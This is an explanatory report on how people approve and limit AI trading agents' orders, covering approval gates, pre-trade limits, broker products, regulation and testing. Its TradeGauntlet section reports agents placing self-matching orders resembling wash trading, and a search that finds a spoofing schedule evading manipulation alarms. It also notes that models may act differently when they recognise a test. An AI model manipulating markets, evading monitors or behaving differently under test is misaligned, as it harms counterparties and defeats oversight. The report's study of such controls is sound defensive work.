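# Human approval of AI trading agents: how several reviewers supervise an agent's orders at a distance, and how that oversight fails

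## AI trading agents and the people who approve their orders

An AI trading agent is software that runs on a language model, reads market data, decides on orders and can send them to a broker, the firm that places a customer's orders on the market. Because the agent trades real money and its model can misread an instruction or act on old data, some owners make it only semi-autonomous. It may fetch prices and draft orders by itself, but other actions need a person's approval.

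Proposed orders wait at an approval gate, the point in the software that holds an action until the required people have approved it. Reviewers, the people entitled to approve or reject the orders, may be at lunch, in a meeting or asleep when a request arrives. Asynchronous approval lets them respond later and from elsewhere, by message or app, while the agent waits or does other work. Delay harms a trade, unlike an expense claim, because prices keep moving in the meantime.

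Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A miss is approving a harmful order, and a false rejection is rejecting a sound one. An order should count as harmful if a careful person with the facts available at the time would have refused it, for example because it was for 10,000 shares when the customer wanted 1,000, or for the stock of a different company with a similar name. Scoring reviewers by profit would be unfair, because a sound order can lose money when the market falls and a terrible one can make money by luck.

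### From the agent's decision to the fill

Suppose an agent decides to buy 1,000 shares of a company that trades near $50. It looks up the price and the cash in the account, then writes an order that specifies the stock, whether to buy or sell, the number of shares, and the terms. A market order is filled at the best price available, whatever that is. A limit order sets the highest price the buyer will pay, and may go unfilled if the market price stays above that limit.

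Robinhood, a large American broker for ordinary investors, describes the commands it gives agents in *Trading with your agent*, a help page for customers. They include separate commands to simulate an order and return warnings, to place an order, and to cancel one that is still open. An approval gate has to sit between simulating an order, which commits the customer to nothing, and placing it, which commits them to the order.

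Once the order arrives, the broker checks it against the account and sends it to a trading firm or exchange, which supplies the other side of the trade. Robinhood charges no commission on stocks. The Information explained in July 2026 that Robinhood earns money from the trading firms and exchanges that receive its customers' orders. An order is filled when a buyer and a seller have a deal at a set price and quantity. A market order in a busy stock usually fills in less time than a person needs to read a notification. Larger orders may fill in pieces, and if 600 of the 1,000 shares have already traded, a cancellation can stop only the other 400.

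A trader cannot simply take back a filled order, because it is a contract with someone else. The seller may have used the proceeds for another trade within the same second, and has no reason to care that the buyer's software picked the wrong stock. Exchanges do cancel trades at plainly absurd prices, but buying the wrong shares at a fair price is not grounds for cancellation. US stock trades settle on the next business day, but the buyer cannot back out in the meantime. The only way out is a new order in the opposite direction, at whatever price the market now offers. If the agent bought 1,000 shares at $50 and the best bid has fallen to $49.40 by the time anyone notices, selling them loses $600, and both trades stay on record.

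A stop button has the same limit. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees who tested an agent before its public release, disabling the agent blocks new instructions but does not cancel or reverse any order Robinhood has already received. The public contract may differ, but the same problem would arise at any broker. A stop control should therefore both block new orders and cancel open ones, though neither step will reverse orders that have already filled.

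### Approving orders, approving plans, and watching

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for at least three arrangements, and they protect the account to very different degrees.

When a reviewer must approve each order, they see the exact stock and size, and no order reaches the broker without their approval. This is the tightest form of control but also the most laborious, because the number of requests grows with the number of trades and each trade must wait for an answer.

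A customer who approves a trading plan is deciding in advance on orders the agent will place later. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives a sample instruction: buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. Once the customer agrees to this rule, the agent makes each purchase without asking again. The rule is easy to read, but it sets no total and no end date. If the stock has twenty such days as it declines, the agent puts $2,000 into it, and every purchase is exactly what the customer approved. Another of Robinhood's samples, rebalancing a portfolio to 20% of one stock and 80% of another, doesn't specify the size of the orders. If a plan is in plain English, the model also has to interpret it, and may do so differently from one day to the next. A plan needs hard limits alongside it, at least on total spending and duration.

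In the loosest arrangement, the agent trades, and the person gets a notice afterward and can switch the agent off. This can prevent the next bad order but not the one in the notice. The faster the agent trades, the more damage it can do before the person reacts. Under the employee test terms, a customer could set up an automation that ran as often as once a minute and placed one or more trades on each run. Someone who checked their phone after an hour-long meeting could find that it had already run sixty times.

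Most real systems will mix these. A desk might let small trades run under an approved plan, with someone watching, and hold the large ones for individual approval.

### What Robinhood offers, and what waits by default

Robinhood let customers connect their own agents in May 2026 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs act on outside services. In late September it added agents to its own app. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), all of its roughly 29 million customers were to get access, with a choice of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agent trades from a dedicated account that holds only what the customer moves into it, and the customer can cap how much it trades at a time.

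The dedicated account is a good control, probably the best one in the product, because it limits losses even when nobody is paying attention. An outside agent can trade only in that account, but it can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

Since the launch, Robinhood has changed whether an agent's orders wait for the customer's approval by default. In its May announcement, Robinhood (2026) said agents would preview orders "when appropriate". It offered opt-in manual approval for purchases on its new credit card for agents, but not for trades. By July employees were testing an unfinished on/off setting called Trade Approvals. Accounts of the September release conflict. Roberts said users could opt for confirmation, whereas Robinhood tells customers on its product page that they review each trade before the agent places it, with approvals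 "turned on by default". The company is the better authority on its own default.

Finder, a comparison site, reported in November 2026 that approvals are on by default for the in-app agents but still rolling out for outside agents, and that not all customers have them.

If a customer uses an outside agent and has no approval setting, the only checks on its orders are any provided by the agent's instructions or the program that runs it. Robinhood warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it to act without asking. An instruction to ask first is weaker than an approval gate at the broker, because the agent can still place orders if the model misunderstands the instruction. A gate holds the order regardless of what the model has understood, although the customer can switch it off.

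Actual use is much smaller than the 29 million figure suggests. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July and were mostly experimenting. Some used the agents only for research, and others set several agents against each other to compare results. Roberts put the number of customers with such accounts at over 150,000 in late September. Finder later put it at about 200,000, which is under 1% of Robinhood's customers, with more than $1.6 billion in trades. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the company's October earnings call that the accounts held over $250 million, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That averages about $1,250 per customer across 200,000 customers.

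Roberts also reported that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those were all completed trades averaging $53, a single day would account for the entire $1.6 billion. Most must therefore be something else, presumably requests for prices and account data. This matters when estimating how many approvals an agent will generate, because placing orders may require approval, while reading data does not.

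Two further products will make it harder for customers to keep approvals on. Robinhood lists "Loops", which would let an agent research and trade continuously or on a schedule, as coming soon. Tenev also told investors that round-the-clock stock trading would arrive before the end of the year. Roberts quotes the company's pitch for an overnight strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. Since a sleeping customer can't approve orders, either the orders wait until morning, when the opportunity may have gone, or the customer turns approvals off.

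eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect outside agents through MCP, according to Roberts. Finder adds Webull to that list and says its agents can trade futures and event contracts, which Robinhood's agents cannot yet do. Finder describes Public and SoFi as keeping the AI inside their own apps, so Public may well offer both built-in AI and connections for outside agents. SoFi's Composer is the most conservative of these products. It executes fixed strategies that the customer has already reviewed, so the customer approves the plan and no model reinterprets it.

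### Who does the approving

In the retail products, the account holder is the only approver. Robinhood's agent account is an individual, self-directed account, and the company states that it does not supervise or audit the agents and that the customer is responsible for the agents' trades. It is unclear how far this settles legal liability, and firms have duties of their own. A single approver knows that checking the orders is their job, but if they are tired or distracted, no colleague is there to catch what they miss.

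An investment firm can split the review of an agent's orders among several people. The trader knows the market, the portfolio manager knows why the fund wants the position, and a risk officer knows how large a position the fund can bear. Having several reviewers raises questions such as how many must agree and what each one assumes the others have checked. No retail customer faces these questions, so the experience of Robinhood's customers will not help answer them.

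Capital-markets firms seem to be in less of a hurry than the retail brokers. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms surveyed had generative AI in production, but as the title indicates, few had given it much freedom to act. "In production" can mean no more than summarising research. Professional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. People stay involved where AI does take part in execution. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the asset manager Acadian, discusses how the two work together.

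In crypto, by contrast, Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, told Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. Both forecasts come from interested parties, since traders have jobs to protect and Svanevik sells a product to people who trade crypto. The retail figures show that agents already trade real money in small accounts, but they give little indication of when large desks will follow.

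### The example desk

From here on, this report uses one imaginary trading desk as its running example, because arguments about reviewers quickly get vague without numbers. All the desk's figures are invented, and they are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Feature of the desk | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Length of the trading day | 6.5 hours |
| Orders the agent proposes per day | 200 |
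| Harmful orders among them | 2 |
| Sound orders among them | 198 |
| Reviewers | 3 |
| Share of harmful orders that one reviewer alone catches | 60% |
| Share of sound orders that one reviewer alone wrongly rejects | 5% |

The day has 390 minutes, so a new order arrives roughly every two minutes. A reviewer who checked all 200 orders alone, for one minute each, would spend three hours and twenty minutes on them, about half the working day. The gaps between orders would be too short to do much else.

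On an average day, the reviewer would catch 1.2 of the 2 harmful orders (60%) and wrongly reject 9.9 of the 198 sound ones (5%). Only about one in nine of the roughly eleven daily rejections would stop a harmful order, because sound orders greatly outnumber harmful ones. If catching one harmful order doesn't affect the chance of catching the other, the reviewer would stop both on 36% of days (0.6 × 0.6) and let at least one through on the other 64%.

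## Deciding which orders must wait for a person

Most of the 200 orders that the example desk's agent proposes each day aren't worth a reviewer's time. Buying forty more shares of a stock the desk has held for years can do little harm. Reviewing every action to the same standard either slows the routine ones or lets a serious one get through, according to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) design guide *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*.

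AWS recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into those it may take alone, those it may take while notifying someone, and those that need approval. A filter removes forbidden actions before any reviewer sees them. For trading it is clearer to treat the forbidden actions as a group of their own, which makes four:

- Barred: code rejects the order, and the reviewers cannot approve it.
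- Held for approval: the order waits at the gate until the required people agree.
- Allowed with notice: the order goes to the broker at once, and the reviewers get a message.
- Allowed silently: the order goes out and appears only in the log.

Code outside the model has to select the orders that wait for a person. If the model selected them itself, an agent that misread 1,000 shares as 100 or 10,000 would repeat the mistake when it estimated the risk.

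### Pre-trade limits come first

Pre-trade limits account for most of the barred group. They are checks in code that block an order before it reaches the market. Typical limits cap the value of one order, the distance between its price and the current quote, the total holding in one stock and the number of orders per minute. Others block repeats of an order just sent, or orders for any stock outside an approved list. These checks are crude, since none of them tests whether the trade is a good idea. But they take a fraction of a second and don't become less reliable over the day.

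Speed alone makes these limits necessary. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gave an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted its rule on them. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If two minutes pass before anyone notices, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. An agent built on a language model is far slower, but the program that passes its orders to the broker may not be.

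For the same reason, orders need limits after the approval gate as well as before it. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, according to the SEC's 2013 order against it. A person could have checked and approved all 212 customer orders without finding anything wrong, because the fault was in the software that carried them out.

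Limits should also count orders that have not yet filled. Ten open buy orders of $9,000 each all pass a $10,000 per-order cap, but if they fill in the same minute, the desk has spent $90,000. The SEC therefore requires brokers to measure exposure by orders entered rather than trades completed. Brokers may discount orders that are unlikely to fill, provided they keep checking the model they use to calculate the discount. A small desk can count every open order in full.

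### Sorting what passes the limits

A size limit for approval should apply to the holding that would result from an order, rather than to the order itself. Traders routinely split a large purchase into small ones to avoid pushing up the price, and an agent may do the same. If the limit applies only to single orders, the agent could build a large position that nobody has approved.

A trader cannot take back a filled order, so how reversible it is depends on the cost of closing the position. If buyers offer $50.00 for a heavily traded stock and sellers ask $50.01, someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses one cent. In a thinly traded stock with a best bid of $9.80 and a best offer of $10.20, the same person loses 40 cents, or almost 4%. Moving cash to an outside account may be impossible to undo, and an agent that only trades has no need to do it, so such transfers belong in the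 barred group.

Holding unfamiliar orders for review catches mistakes that a size limit misses. An agent that confuses two companies with similar names will often propose a stock the desk has never owned, perhaps for a modest sum. The first short sale, the first use of a new order type and the first orders after a change of model are also worth reviewing, because the desk based its limits on experience that doesn't cover these cases.

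The remaining test is whether the order adds risk to the account or removes it.

### Why an order that reduces risk should seldom wait

A purchase that waits for approval leaves the money in cash and at worst misses a gain, but a sale that waits leaves the desk holding stock that can fall. If $40,000 of shares fall 5% before a reviewer answers, the desk loses $2,000 on a position the agent had already tried to close.

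The price could just as easily rise while a sale waits for approval, so holding sales doesn't necessarily lose money on average. But it leaves the desk exposed for longer, probably at the worst moment. When the whole market falls, many sales arrive together, and if the gate holds them all, the desk can sell only as fast as reviewers answer their phones.

A sell order does not always reduce risk, though. If the desk owns 400 shares and the agent sells 1,000, the desk is now short 600, meaning it has sold 600 borrowed shares and will lose money if the price rises, with no limit on the loss. Selling a holding that offsets another bet can also increase the total risk. Canceling an unfilled buy order removes risk, but canceling a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a set level, removes a protection. The code should therefore compare the whole account's exposure before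 and after the action instead of relying on the type of order.

Even a real reduction needs a limit. An agent that acted on a false news story could sell everything the desk owns, and each sale would qualify for the exception. The price limit should still apply, and once the day's sales pass a set total, further sales should wait for approval. Below that total, notifying a reviewer is enough, because the reviewer then has a chance to stop the next sale.

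### Ten orders at the example desk

Suppose the desk manages $1 million, trades only US stocks, never sells short and follows these invented rules. Code blocks any order that is above $100,000 or priced more than 5% from the current quote, and any sale of more shares than the desk owns. The gate holds a purchase for a person's approval if it would take a holding above $50,000, is the first purchase of that stock, or would cost more than 1% to reverse. It also holds any action that removes a protection or changes the agent's rules. Sales that reduce risk go out with a notice until they total $200,000 in a day. Other purchases go out without a notice unless they exceed $5,000.

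Shares in the table cost $50 unless it gives another price.

| Proposed action | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 40 shares ($2,000) of a stock in which the desk holds $20,000 | Silent | Small, familiar and cheap to reverse |
| Buy 300 shares ($15,000) of a stock in which the desk holds $10,000 | Notice | Above $5,000, but the holding stays moderate |
| Buy 60 shares ($3,000) of a stock in which the desk holds $48,000 | Held | The holding would reach $51,000 |
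| Buy 20 shares ($1,000) of a company the desk has never traded | Held | Possibly the wrong company |
| Buy 400 more shares ($4,080) of a stock with a bid of $9.80 and an offer of $10.20 | Held | Reversing it would cost almost 4% |
| Buy 10,000 shares ($500,000) | Barred | Five times the cap on a single order |
| Sell 800 of the 1,000 shares the desk owns ($40,000) | Notice | Removes risk |
| Sell 1,000 shares when the desk owns 400 | Barred | Would leave the desk short 600 shares |
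| Cancel the stop-loss order on a $40,000 holding | Held | Removes a protection |
| Change the agent's own rule so that it buys after a 1% fall, not 2% | Held | Affects every later purchase |

The $3,000 purchase looks trivial, and the reviewer may well approve it. But without the test on the resulting holding, the agent could keep buying $3,000 at a time until the holding reached $80,000 or $100,000, all without anyone's approval.

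The rule change spends no money on the day it is made, but it may multiply the number of purchases for months, so it should wait for a person's approval whatever the size of the individual trades. The agent should not be able to raise the $100,000 cap at all, and whoever changes the cap should do so in a system the agent can't access.

The table's order for 10,000 shares is rejected because it exceeds the cap. But the same tenfold mistake on the 40-share purchase produces an order for 400 shares, worth $20,000, which goes out with a notice under these rules. A desk worried about this error could also hold any order several times larger than the agent's usual size in that stock.

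Whether holding some orders for review works better than reviewing them all depends on how many harmful orders are blocked, held or sent out unreviewed. Suppose the rules hold 20 of the 200 daily orders, about one every twenty minutes. Suppose also that an average day brings two harmful orders, of which the limits block 1, the rules hold 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 go out unreviewed. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful orders they see stops 0.36, so the system stops 1.36. With no limits, a reviewer who read all 200 orders and caught the same share would stop 1.2. Wrongly rejected orders also fall from about ten a day to one.

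Without the limits, the orders they would have blocked go to the reviewer, and sorting does worse than reading everything. The gate then holds 1.6 harmful orders, and the reviewer catches 0.96 of them. The gain in this example therefore comes from the limits rather than the shorter queue, unless the shorter queue makes the reviewer more careful. The desk can replace these guesses by running past orders through its rules in a simulation. Holding more orders also has a drawback, because too many requests tire reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines several failures, including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

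### What the law requires

None of the main US and EU rules requires a person to approve every order. They rely on limits in code, monitoring, and named people who are responsible for the system. The rules apply to firms, not to the retail customer who connects an agent.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duties | Human approval of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system | Automated limits and a yearly certificate from the chief executive | Not required |
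| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokers that belong to FINRA | A supervisory system with named supervisors | Not required for each order |
| RTS 6 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Limits, live monitoring and a kill function | Only to override a limit |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | A design that lets people oversee and stop the system | Not required; two people must confirm certain biometric matches |

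#### The US market access rule

Under Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011), a broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit limit for the customer or a capital limit for the broker itself. It must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that appear to duplicate another order. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks that another broker can perform better. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, that certificate is based on periodic testing of the limits.

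A person's approval cannot replace automated limits. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), manual checks are enough only if people handle the order by hand throughout, as when a floor broker takes it by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to execute the order, the broker needs automated limits. The staff's answers are guidance, not law, but they suggest that a desk is unlikely to satisfy the rule with careful reviewers alone.

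The limits also cover orders from a customer's agent, because the rule applies both to orders that people type and to orders that computers generate. If the customer's broker reaches an exchange only through another broker, that other broker must apply the limits. But the rule exists to limit the broker's financial exposure, so a customer with $50,000 in cash could put all of it into the wrong stock without exceeding any credit limit. Customers who want tighter protection have to set their own limits.

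#### FINRA's supervision rule and its advice on agents

FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight, requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business and to put qualified supervisors in charge (Rule 3110). A senior supervisor must review the firm's transactions and document the review in writing, but can select transactions by risk and review them after the trade. The rule therefore makes someone responsible for the agent's trading but doesn't require anyone to approve each order beforehand. People at a broker who design or significantly modify an algorithmic trading strategy must also register with FINRA, so a broker's own desk should be careful about who approves changes to the agent's rules.

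FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its December 2025 oversight report, lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" as a risk. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, but leaves the decision to them. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an account by FINRA executive Ruppert of talks with member firms, names trade execution agents as one type the industry is starting to explore. It also states that the document creates no new requirements.

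The law firm Snell & Wilmer sees a larger change, arguing in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that a firm's supervisory obligations "shift materially" once an AI system can act. The two positions can be reconciled because the wording of Rule 3110 is the same, but a reasonable system for supervising software that drafts summaries would not be reasonable for software that buys shares.

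FINRA's newest advice is stricter. Its 2027 report, published on December 7, 2026, suggests narrow system access, detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. Firms are not required to follow these suggestions. Taken literally, the last one would rule out an agent that places its own orders, though FINRA may have had in mind agents that do office work. A desk can come close to following it by giving the broker login only to the approval gate, so the agent can submit proposals but cannot trade.

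#### The EU's rule on algorithmic trading

Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, is the technical standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm under MiFID II, the EU's main securities law. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function must both monitor it in real time, and alerts must follow within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders.

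Someone designated by senior management must authorize an algorithm before its first use and before any substantial update, which supports holding the rule change in the table for approval. The firm must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat. When the strategy reaches the cap, the system shuts it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This is a useful model for an agent with an approved plan, because a person has to check again after, say, twenty purchases instead of after each one.

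RTS 6 comes closest to requiring approval of a single order in its rule on overrides. When a limit blocks a trade that the firm still wants to make, the firm may override the limit for that trade only, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorize it. The example desk bans overrides entirely, which is stricter and simpler for a small team to run.

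Having a person approve every order probably won't exempt a firm from RTS 6. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention", but a related regulation, 2017/565, treats intervention as limited when an automated system makes decisions at any stage of creating, routing or executing an order. An agent that picks the stock and the quantity makes such decisions, even if a person approves the order. RTS 6 generally doesn't apply to private customers trading their own money through an ordinary broker.

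#### The AI Act and its two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that the people in charge can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It requires two people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

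The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not trading securities, so Article 14 does not normally cover a trading agent. The Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity, so they do not apply to someone who uses an agent for their own savings.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, where they apply, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

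### Congress's questions about retail agents

In the US, a broker's duties are uncertain when a customer brings an outside agent. The broker must apply its ordinary limits, but Robinhood and others describe such agents as third-party tools that they do not supervise. In a letter on June 23, 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC whether that description changes a broker's duties. They sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and requested answers by July 31.

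In their letter, Foster and Sherman asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits and "trade approval procedures". They also asked about the liability of AI developers, when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC needed new powers from Congress. Another worry was that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades at once. Human approval offers little protection against that, since each customer sees only their own order, which may look sensible. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) describes the letter as a request for information that could lead to new rules, not an accusation of wrongdoing.

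*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post, found no published SEC response to the lawmakers' letter as of August 13, and no later public answer is known. A month before the letter, Atkins warned in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that the agency can suffocate innovation when it is "too inclined to treat novelty as inherently suspect". His speech makes a federal requirement for customers to approve their agents' trades look unlikely while he is chairman.

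## Testing and confining the agent in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what software can reach, to contain its mistakes. People who build trading agents use the word both for a place to test the agent without real money and for the boundary around it once it trades for real. A trading desk needs both because testing finds some errors before they cost money, but every kind of test leaves something out, so the boundary has to limit the damage from errors the tests missed.

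### Replaying the past

In a historical replay, or backtest, the agent receives old prices and news as if they were new, and software calculates what its orders would have earned. A year of trading may take only a few hours to replay. The desk can also run the orders through its limits and approval rules, and count how many these would have blocked or held.

A language model tested on past data may already know what happened next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when it read company earnings calls from 2019. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge did not help.

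In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the middle of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51% to 62% lower in the later one. Other differences between the periods may explain part of the drop, but GPT-4o and two other models also correctly answered more than 85% of questions about past market moves.

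Newer models have the same problem. The *HindsightBench* test (2026) gives models economic data with the true date, a false date or no date. All six 2026 models in the test showed hindsight when they saw a date, according to Ren and colleagues.

Hindsight could also make the approval rules look better than they are. An agent trained on news of a company's collapse is unlikely to propose a reckless purchase of its shares, so the replay may contain fewer bad orders than live trading will. Replaying only data from after the model's training cutoff avoids this problem, but for a new model that may leave just a few months of data.

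One run of each replay isn't enough, because the same model can choose differently when shown the same data again. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) gave models each recorded crypto market situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90% to 95%.

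A replay of recorded prices cannot show market impact, the effect of the agent's own orders on the price, because the recorded prices stay the same even if the agent buys 10,000 shares.

### Simulated markets

A simulated market generates its own prices, so the model can't have memorized them, and the desk can simulate a crash whenever it wants. Prices can also respond to the agent's orders, but only in the way the designer assumed.

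Assumptions about how orders are filled can change which agent looks best. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) compared twelve strategies, five of which used language models, on the same artificial prices under six sets of assumptions. In volatile markets, only one of the top three strategies under near-perfect fills stayed in the top three under any harsher setting. The runs were short and the leading scores were close together, so the rankings were already fragile.

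Under the harshest assumptions, only 37% to 54% of orders filled, mainly because they reached the market three time steps late. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) used the same simulator and found that the average return fell from 48.6% with ideal fills to 42.3% with realistic ones and 33.0% with tighter limits on speed. A desk that holds orders for approval should include its reviewers' delay in the simulation.

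### TradeGauntlet and the meaning of zero alerts

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) used a simulated market to test automatic controls on trading agents. Its "gates" are pre-trade limits in code, with no human reviewers. Separate alarms check the orders afterward for patterns that resemble market manipulation.

The experiment consisted of 1,680 sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted twelve simulated minutes, and the agent made one decision per minute. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) cheaply or to act as a market maker, who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. Some sessions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

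The buying task set off no alerts. In market making, every alert was for a self-match, in which the agent's new order traded against one it had already placed. Self-matches can make a market look busier than it is, and deliberate ones are a form of manipulation called wash trading. The table compares market-making sessions without gates to those with the full set of gates.

| Model and instructions | Sessions with alerts, no gates | Sessions with alerts, full gates | Average lots both bought and sold, no gates | Average lots both bought and sold, full gates |
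|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The gates removed every self-match but reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trades by about 15%. Most of that drop was unrelated to self-matches. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on the number of different prices it could quote at once, and only 16 would have matched its own orders. A desk could probably keep the self-match check, relax the limit on prices and recover most of the lost trades. In the buying task, the cap on total open orders reduced Haiku's completed share of the purchase by 5 percentage points.

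The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without detectably reducing its trades. Haiku traded 2.8 fewer lots per session with the reminder and showed no detectable benefit, so the same instruction can help one model and hinder another.

The gates block the orders that would set off some of the alarms, so zero alerts with the gates on does not show that the agents had learned to behave. One gate rejects any order that would match the agent's own, so the self-match alarm can never go off. If the market normally shows 10 lots at the best price, another gate caps the agent's open orders on each side at 20 lots, while the corresponding alarm needs at least 30, so even a manipulative agent would not set it off.

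Even without gates, zero alerts can mean the alarms missed something. Nandi and colleagues had a search program look for ways to profit from spoofing, which is displaying large orders to move the price and then canceling them. A simple version set off alarms in all 100 test sessions. The program found a version that kept 81% of the gain without setting off any alarms. This version placed two 40-lot orders one after the other, so that the only one on display when it traded was too far from the best price for the alarms to count.

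The schedules found without gates triggered alerts in more than half of the sessions when tested against real stock prices from 2012. Schedules from a new search on those prices triggered alerts in three or four sessions out of 30. A detector trained on similar schedules flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the evasive schedules, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker.

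Both models came from one company, the researchers wrote the gates and alarms themselves, and 118 sessions were incomplete. The argument about zero alerts doesn't depend on these details, because it follows from how the rules interact. A desk should therefore log the orders its limits reject as well as the alerts. The 16 rejected self-matches show that Sonnet was still trying to trade with itself.

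### Paper trading

Paper trading uses live prices and pretend money. The outcome can't be in the agent's training data, because it hasn't happened yet. Collecting a month of evidence takes a month because the test runs in real time.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, compared replay, paper trading and real trading on the crypto exchange OKX. Four methods, one of them based on a language model, ran in all three settings over the same four weeks. Three of the four earned less with real money than on paper. The language model method had the largest gap, gaining 10.10% on paper and 3.72% live. On average, the difference between the intended price and the price obtained was about six times larger in live trading. Paper results were closer to live results than replay results were, but the average gap in returns was only about 9% smaller. The sample is small, and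 stocks may behave differently.

A paper account can only estimate how orders would fill. For example, if a thinly traded stock has a best offer of $10.20, the paper account may fill an order for 400 shares at that price, even though real sellers are offering only 100 shares there and want $10.40 for the rest.

Simulated trading can also hide risk. Barton and colleagues ran a fleet of crypto agents, most of them with paper accounts that used borrowed money. The software charged trading fees but filled orders at exactly the current price. It also closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have, so an agent could survive a price fall that would have wiped out its account on that exchange.

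Long paper-trading runs are a good way to expose faults in the desk's own system. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of the fleet's 35 newly opened positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues recommend placing the protective order in the same step that opens the position. One of their agents opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had been deleted, and was still citing its text three weeks later.

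Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The paper-trading account should therefore have the same commands, instructions and balance as the live one.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent reads data from the real account and proposes orders, but a person decides what to trade and places every order. The desk compares the agent's proposals with the person's trades. This tests the agent on the desk's actual holdings and cash, and its errors lose no money unless the person copies them.

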